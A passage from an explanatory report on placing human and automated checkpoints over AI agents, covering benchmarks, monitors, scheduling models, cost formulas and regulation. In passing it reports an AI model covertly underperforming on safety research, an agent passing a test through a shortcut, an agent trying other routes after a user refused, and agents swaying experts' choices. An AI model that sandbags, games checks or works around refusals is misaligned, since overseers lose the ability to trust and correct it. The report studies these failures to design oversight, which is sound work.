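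The most direct evidence that they are weaker comes from research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so the experienced researchers who judged them were assessing an AI's work. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points.

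Claude Fable 5 did best of the models, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Other researchers would have made the same choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the models are hard to rank against each other, but even the best of them did worse than the researchers.

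The human figure needs some care because it is an estimate. Few researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent. The researchers also had a discussion before settling their scores, while the models judged alone.

Agreement among researchers was 53 per cent before the discussions, barely above chance. It rose to 68 per cent for preferences they held strongly afterwards, and to 77 per cent only after close calls were removed. Humans therefore lead on comparisons where experts can agree. On many ordinary proposals, one expert's approval would be a poor guide to what the next expert thought, and it would be hard to define a missed error.

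Some of the disagreements came from one person misreading the text, which a colleague could point out. Others were real differences over whether a technique would work. A conversation between two reviewers may be more useful than two separate approvals, at least when both have formed a view first.

Choosing between proposals is also a different task from finding a fault in one. TASTE shows that a model would be a poor replacement for the expert at this step, but not how often the expert would stop a bad project.

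Knowing that a step is "knowledge-based" doesn't reliably show whether people do it better than AI, because results vary across kinds of research judgement. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a split within political science, although they mention broader analyses which contend that AI now exceeds a human expert baseline at directing its own research. In their test, the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both tasks are knowledge-based, since no known rule settles either. A company that had people review every knowledge-based step would therefore assign them to the study design, where the model may already be better, as well as to the choice of question, where they might improve on it.

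*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests why weak choices could get past a reviewer. Six models wrote research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and experts compared some of them with papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals fell furthest behind in expected chance of success and least behind in presentation. A reviewer who judges a proposal by how well it reads would therefore rely on the quality that differs least between AI and human work.

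Older research had already found that the benefit of combining people with AI depends on which is better at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* of −0.23, or a little under a quarter of the typical spread between results). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

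The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed losses on decision tasks and did relatively better on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Both kinds of task can require rules or reasoning, so this division doesn't match Rasmussen's either. Most of these experiments gave people a single piece of advice from systems that are now several generations old, and they did not test reading an agent's trace. But in the planning experiment, too, people harmed a better machine's work when they edited plans that had been correct.

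Automated checks can also fail on steps that need little reasoning. Restarting a service is routine, for example, but Anthropic's automated check usually missed actions that exceeded the user's permission when that permission was ambiguous. Human review may help most where the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, whatever level of thinking the step requires.

### When each step looks fine

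All of these predictors apply to one step at a time, but some failures come from several steps combined. In the auditor scenario, the agent selects invoice rows, writes them to a file and sends the file to an approved recipient. A clerk could do each of these steps by habit or by a known rule. The result is still forbidden because the user allowed only summary totals to leave the company.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Reviewers with a full log caught 30 of 40 local violations and 51 of 80 cumulative ones. Reviewers given the statement of combined effect caught 33 local and 58 cumulative violations. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a connection across several steps, and each group caught 23 of those 30. One sentence may be too short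 to explain how a file passed through several others, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

The experimenters supplied the statements themselves, so they also built a monitor that could produce them. It records what the agent does and never uses the agent's own description. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor attaches the history of everything used to make it. If the report draws on raw invoice rows, that history stays with it whatever name the agent saves it under. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's original instruction. It then answers "allowed" or "violation", or "unknown" if gaps in the records prevent it from deciding.

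In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. When the team removed the monitor's memory of earlier steps, it detected 16. Without the user's instruction to compare against, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. This is good evidence that a check on single actions will miss most violations of this kind, however well it classifies each action.

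The monitor could also block actions. With one small open model as the agent, blocking cut the runs that ended in a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. These results assume complete records. When some records were missing, the monitor found only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" case reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. The location of this checkpoint would change from run to run, depending on where records were missing, so a list of steps sorted by level could not show it in advance.

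They also warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers, and recommend testing this with deliberately false statements. The web-agent experiment gives some reason for concern, because its checklist made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

Another kind of failure, deliberately poor work, falls outside the taxonomy. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, regards as sabotage. Reason defines slips and mistakes as failures to achieve what someone intended, so deliberately poor work is closer to a violation. It could occur at any level, and a company could not predict how often from an error rate measured on other work.

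### What official guidance looks at

Governments and cloud providers mostly decide where to require human review based on each step's consequences. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. The article was originally due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

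To make oversight effective, Article 14 also requires that the people responsible for it be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Most approval screens don't provide the independent check that this rule requires.

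In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour by the agent. It also asks organisations to audit whether their oversight is effective. Emailing a customer would count as irreversible even though writing the email takes no special reasoning.

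Amazon Web Services gives developers more detailed instructions in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which lets an agent read data without approval but requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. The risk rating also depends on circumstances such as the time of day and recent anomalies. Fixed rules must determine the final rating, because a malicious document could cause a language model to rate a dangerous request as harmless.

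The guidance warns that sending everything to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". For truly routine operations, it allows a reviewer to approve a narrow pattern once and let later matches through. The reviewer then makes the judgement when writing the rule. This may be a better use of attention, but in Yan's experiment people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who reviewed each action.

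AWS says its method pauses agents only where human judgement "actually changes the outcome", but it assigns tiers by the type of operation and its risk. These determine how much it matters to catch an error, but they don't show whether the reviewer will catch it. AWS recommends checking approval records for signs of fatigue, but those records can't show how many errors reviewers missed.

It also tells developers to give the reviewer the agent's chain of reasoning, along with the data sources and possible consequences. The reasoning would help someone find a flaw in a plan, but the reviewer would see the agent's argument before looking at anything else, whereas Hossain's monitor left out the agent's account. None of the experiments with agents has compared showing the evidence first with showing the argument first on the same errors.

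## How can checkpoints be placed, step by step?

A check halfway through a task interrupts the user, but if the user checks only at the end, the agent may have gone wrong early and have to redo most of the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the placement of checks as a scheduling problem. Its model uses only the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time that people and the agent spend, not the kind of thinking each step requires.

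### Scheduling checks to save time

The team first watched eight people use AI agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and copying scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most followed the same routine. They *confirmed* the result by comparing the final screen with what they wanted. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by checking the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. Then they *corrected* the agent and waited while it *redid* the rest.

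The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In one case, the list recorded a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone who read only the list would have missed the error.

In the model, the agent has a probability p(k) of doing step k correctly, and once it makes an error, everything after it counts as wrong. If the user last confirmed the work at step i, the chance that it is still right at step j is

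P(i, j) = p(i+1) × p(i+2) × … × p(j)

and the chance that the first error comes at step m is

F(i, m) = P(i, m−1) × [1 − p(m)]

If the next check comes at step j, the expected time from step i to the end is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × T\*(j) + Σ F(i, m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + T\*(m−1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j, and T\*(k) is the shortest expected time from step k onwards. The first term is the time the check takes. The second applies when the work is right and the agent continues. The third covers each step where the first error might be. In each case, the user inspects the steps up to the error, explains the correction, waits for the agent to redo the work, and continues from the last good step. A program starts at the final step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from every earlier step.

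Suppose two steps remain, and each confirmation, inspection and redone step takes one minute. Correction time doesn't affect the schedule, so it can be left out. If the agent gets each step right 85 per cent of the time, one check at the end takes an average of 2.4 minutes, while checking after each step takes 3.1. If the agent is right only half the time, checking after each step is quicker, taking 8 minutes instead of 8.5.

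The model assumes that the output is clearly right or wrong, that errors carry forward, and that users don't know the task well enough to go straight to the bad step. It also assumes that users who check the work always judge it correctly. Yet in 5 of the team's 40 early trials, participants failed to identify an existing error. In two of these, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was unclear whether that was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find where. A missed error also misdirects the search, because the model treats a confirmed step as proof that all earlier steps were right. If a user wrongly confirms step 6, the next search starts at step 7, after the error.

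Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With the scheduled checks, people took an average of 229 seconds per task, 13.54 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the participants (81 per cent) preferred the scheduled checks.

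Every task in that comparison contained an error. At the error rates the team used in the model, the agent would complete about a third of the tasks without an error, and extra checks would only slow those down. The saving in everyday use would therefore probably be smaller.

Participants tended to see the shopping task as trivial and expected few checks. But the agent had its highest error rate per step on that task (12.5 per cent), so the model scheduled checks more often. A designer who sorted tasks by the thinking they require could easily have made the same mistake.

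### What a checkpoint is worth

The schedule minimises time, so paying the wrong supplier counts for no more than putting the wrong pen in a shopping basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and making checks compulsory for high-stakes actions. A simpler approach is to apply the earlier formula for the value of a review to each checkpoint:

V = p × d × L − c

Here *p* is the error rate, *d* the catch rate, *L* the loss averted per catch and *c* the cost of the review. The table applies this to the six invoice steps. All figures are illustrative and are for a company that often pays much larger invoices than the one for the office chairs. Labour costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute.

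| Step | p | d | L | Loss averted per item | Cost of review | Human check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the fields | 0.5% | 10% | $200 | $0.10 | $0.33 | No |
| 2. Match to the order | 1% | 5% | $500 | $0.25 | $0.50 | No |
| 3. Choose a ledger code | 4% | 20% | $100 | $0.80 | $1.00 | No |
| 4. Settle an uncovered dispute | 15% | 50% | $2,000 | $150.00 | $10.00 | Yes |
| 5. Write to the supplier | 2% | 50% | $300 | $3.00 | $1.00 | Yes |
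| 6. Release the payment | 0.3% | 10% | $20,000 | $6.00 | $0.50 | Yes |

The table lists a wrong bank account under payment, where the loss occurs, even if the agent misread the account in step 1. This avoids counting the loss twice. The loss from a dispute is larger than the $400 storage charge because a bad decision could set a precedent for later deliveries.

The taxonomy and the formula give the same result for the dispute but different results for the payment. The reviewer catches only one payment error in ten, but the loss is large enough to justify a 30-second check. Whether the ledger code is worth reviewing depends on the catch rate. If a better screen showed what the purchase was for and raised that rate to 50 per cent, each review would avert $2 in losses and cost $1.

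So far, *c* covers only the reviewer's time. If the reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the good items, at a cost of *w* each, the value becomes

V = p × d × L − c − (1 − p) × f × w

For payments, this changes little. If the reviewer wrongly holds 2 per cent of good payments and each delay costs $15 to sort out, the value of the check falls by 30 cents to $5.20.

The dispute is different because overturning a good decision could cost as much as letting a bad one through. If the reviewer overturns one good decision in ten, at $2,000 each, the average cost is $170 per dispute and the check loses $30 per dispute. The check pays only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about 8 per cent of good decisions. If the reviewer never overturned a good decision, catching just over 3 per cent of bad ones would be enough. A reviewer with doubts should therefore first ask for the missing fact, perhaps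 by phoning the warehouse. If an unfounded doubt costs only $30 in delay, doubting one good decision in ten costs an average of $2.55 per dispute.

There may not be time for every worthwhile check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading everything their agents produce would take even the company's non-technical employees half their working week. When time is short, a company should rank checks by the loss they prevent per minute of review. On the figures above, that is $15 for the dispute, $12 for the payment and $3 for the letter.

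### Adding an automated check

Suppose an automated check inspects each payment first and catches 89 per cent of the errors, the share of dangerous commands that auto mode stopped in Anthropic's experiment. It prevents an average loss of 0.003 × 0.89 × $20,000, or about $53 per payment. The errors it misses would still cost an average of $6.60 per payment.

A human reviewer who catches 10 per cent of those remaining errors averts another $0.66 per payment, 16 cents more than the review costs. But the testers in Anthropic's study refused only about 5 per cent of the commands that auto mode missed. At that rate, the reviewer averts $0.33, and the company loses 17 cents per payment on the human check. A company that measures only its reviewers' overall catch rate won't know whether they catch closer to 5 or 10 per cent of the remaining errors.

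The human check becomes worthwhile again when a wrong payment would cost more than about $30,000, assuming the same error and catch rates. The company could therefore set a limit above which a person reviews the payment. It should also apply the limit to a supplier's total over several weeks, because smaller payments can add up to the same loss.

The 89 per cent may not apply to payments, or even to other work on a computer. In one set of 102 dangerous file tasks in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode blocked only 3.9 per cent of the harmful commands and wrongly blocked the same share of their harmless counterparts. An automated payment check that did no better would prevent $2.34 in losses per payment and leave nearly all the errors for the reviewer. Automated checks suit obvious dangers, but a company needs to test them on the errors its own agent makes.

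Making an action reversible reduces the loss from an error even if nobody catches it beforehand. The same paper tested YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent undo its changes. The test used no approval check. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent chose when to undo its work, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A company could get a similar benefit by waiting a day before sending approved payments, though there is no direct evidence here that this would prevent much loss.

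Salerno and colleagues suggest showing in each permission prompt whether the user could recover from the action. This would help people decide which prompts deserve attention, but its effect on catch rates has not been measured.

### Putting firm rules in code

Some steps need neither a reviewer nor a model that judges whether an action is dangerous. For example, a bank's agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes an account, and ordinary code can block the change until it has. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways to enforce this rule in simulated customer service.

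Their first design used code to divide each conversation into phases, with customer verification before any account changes. It didn't work well because the code had to infer which phase the agent was in. If the inference was wrong, the agent could change an account without verifying the customer. Their second design put the rule in the tools. The agent could work in any way, but tools that changed an account would not run until the customer was verified.

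| Design | Tasks with an unauthorised change | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.0091 |
| Control by phase | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.0155 |
| Control on each tool | 0% | 49.0% | $0.0224 |

With the control on each tool, none of 467 changes happened before verification. The success rate was slightly higher, which could be chance, but there was no sign that the control made the agent less useful. This comparison used one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, on one set of banking tasks, with all the necessary documents supplied.

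Written instructions were less reliable than the control on each tool. With another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the instructions cut the share of tasks with an unauthorised change from 41.7 to 15.6 per cent, but the share completed correctly also fell, from 25.0 to 15.6 per cent.

In the invoice pipeline, the payment tool could be set to run only if the order matches, the bank account is in the supplier's record and the required approvals are present. This suits rule-based steps if the rule is complete and current. If the company changed a $50,000 limit, the code would keep enforcing the old one until someone updated it. Someone should therefore review the rules whenever company policy changes, since each review affects every later invoice.

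*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage. It recommends applying rules that forbid actions first, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sending the rest to a person. This order makes sense because an action that breaks a firm rule never reaches a tired reviewer who might approve it.

### Keeping people for disputes and exceptions

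Code can't decide whether to pay for storage when company policy doesn't cover it, so disputes and exceptions like this should go to a person. But a recent experiment raises doubts about how much independent judgement people contribute.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The specialists had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Unknown to them, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

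They chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. More than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

Neither option was wrong, so the result doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors. The specialists also worked alongside the agent from the start, while a reviewer usually arrives afterwards. But Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the company's summary of the trial, presents the result as a problem for human oversight, and it is relevant to the storage dispute. A manager who reads the agent's case for paying may approve the payment and believe the decision was their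 own. Requiring a written reason for each approval would be a weak safeguard if reviewers repeat the agent's reasons.

It would be better for the reviewer to read the contract, the supplier's messages and the warehouse's answer first, and record a provisional decision before seeing the agent's. Experiments with agents support using independent records but haven't tested whether reviewers should read them before seeing the agent's decision. Even if this doubled the review time to 20 minutes, the review would cost $20 and avert an expected loss of $150, provided the reviewer still caught half of the bad decisions.

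### Before, during or after the run

The timing of a review affects what the reviewer can find. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh compare steering an agent before it runs, monitoring it while it runs and auditing its work afterwards. They observed a computational biology lab that tests coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks.

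In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The lab's rule is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer was within the permitted range and passed the automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited how the agent reached its answer.

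Such an audit can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe another system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find which two US presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. They advise against using a model's explanation of its own work as an audit record, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

In their example of monitoring, the lead researcher looks at a plot of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so the researcher can see at a glance whether the agent is analysing the right signal. But the lab uses both Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If an agent doesn't adjust for this when moving data between them, it labels every movement one frame too early or too late, and the plot still looks plausible. A program that compares a few labels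 with known frames might find this error more easily than a person.

The lab examined its agents' work only after each run. The plot therefore shows what a person might look for during a run, but not whether they would notice a problem in time to stop the agent.

Steering means that an expert tries to prevent errors by giving the agent more detailed instructions. In one small test, the lab's agent did slightly worse with a minimal prompt, while a detailed prompt cost more because the agent used more tokens. The expert also has to spend time on the instructions and foresee what might go wrong. Few people would think, for example, to warn an agent against using one fly to represent the whole group.

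Neither of the lab's errors required deep reasoning to avoid. The first broke a known rule and the second was a slip, but a reviewer looking at the finished result could miss both. Passi and Singh don't report how often each kind of oversight catches errors, so their fieldwork can't show which kind works best, though it suggests that a company needs more than one.

When an agent processes invoices, an accountant could approve the price tolerances and supplier accounts before it starts. During the run, a person should review disputes and unusually large payments before the agent acts on them, because the company may not be able to undo those actions. An accountant can audit a sample of the ledger codes afterwards, since there is still time to correct them before the books close.

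### AI supervisors at irreversible actions

A second AI could check each hard-to-undo action during the agent's run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, emailed customers and adjusted stock. Before each of these actions, and before the agent declared the task finished, a supervisor model saw the work so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per run.

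To measure whether an intervention helped, the experimenters restored the shop to its state just before the action, replaced the action with the supervisor's, and let the agent continue five times. They also let it continue five times from its original action. They took the difference between the two success rates as the effect of the intervention and subtracted 5 points for each interruption.

The supervisors saw 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. An unnecessary intervention in one of the 25 counted as a false alarm.

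| Supervisor | Net score, all runs | Gain in success rate, failing runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half. Intervening was evidently easier than choosing the right action at the right moment. The top two supervisors scored too closely to rank, and one is a small model whose weights anyone can download. A company might therefore be able to afford a supervisor at every irreversible action, although each run had 17 of these on average.

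GPT-6.1 Sol was better at explaining failures than preventing them. When it saw the whole record of a run and knew the run had failed, its suggested correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points. Its live interventions on the same runs raised the rate by 14.5 points less. It tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterward. The other three supervisors that took both tests showed no clear gap. A company should therefore choose a supervisor by testing it live, not by how well it explains past failures.

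These results come from one simulated shop with small models as the agents, and 41 of the 62 failing runs came from the same model. Failures were also far more common than in a working business, where false alarms could matter more. Canale and Soulis included no human reviewers, so we can't tell whether a person would have done better or what a person would add behind an AI supervisor.

### Asking less often and measuring what people catch

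Code and automated checks can reduce the number of decisions that reach a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports an 84 per cent cut in permission prompts from letting Claude Code run commands freely inside a sandbox, which limits what the commands can affect. That figure doesn't show whether people reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) explores this with a simulation in which each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next. The best policy depended on the assumptions about fatigue, and fewer prompts helped only if the important ones remained. Neither this simulation nor Yan's experiment gives reason to think that cutting prompts alone improves the catch rate, although it does save time.

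A pipeline can also ask for human review when there are signs of trouble. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. When a user refuses an action, the agent should treat that as refusing other ways of doing the same thing too. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

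A company that plants errors to measure its catch rate has to keep them harmless, as Anthropic did with its test commands. For example, it could show a reviewer an invoice with the wrong bank account while blocking the payment. Some planted errors should be ones the automated check misses, since those show whether the reviewer catches anything the check doesn't.

Measuring this precisely takes many planted errors. In the payment example, the reviewer must catch at least 7.6 per cent of the errors that get past the automated check to justify 50 cents of review. If reviewers catch 10 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about six points, so the company can't tell whether the review is worth its cost. It would need about 600 planted errors to tell, which would take 120,000 payments if it planted one error in every 200.

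Planting errors more often would give an answer sooner but might make reviewers more alert than usual. Alex Wauters, who made the game described on scalex.dev, warns that threats are much rarer in everyday work than in the game. Anthropic avoided this problem by planting only one command per session, which took more than a thousand testers. A small company probably can't measure its catch rate this precisely and would do better to reserve human review for errors that would cost far more than the break-even amount.

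Planted errors might also train reviewers if the company tells them what they missed. Feedback may have helped participants in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but only within a single session, so we don't know whether any improvement would last in a real job.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

To avoid losing skills, an accountant could settle one dispute a week without the agent and match a batch of ordinary invoices by hand every month. If each dispute took half an hour, the weekly practice would cost $30, compared with $2,000 for one bad decision in the example.

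Passi and Singh likewise want organisations to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, but they don't test how much this helps. There is no direct evidence here that regular practice preserves the skill of people who review agents, so the case for it rests on the studies of pilots and doctors described earlier. A company could test it by having only some of its reviewers practise, then a year later giving all of them the same disputes to settle without the agent.
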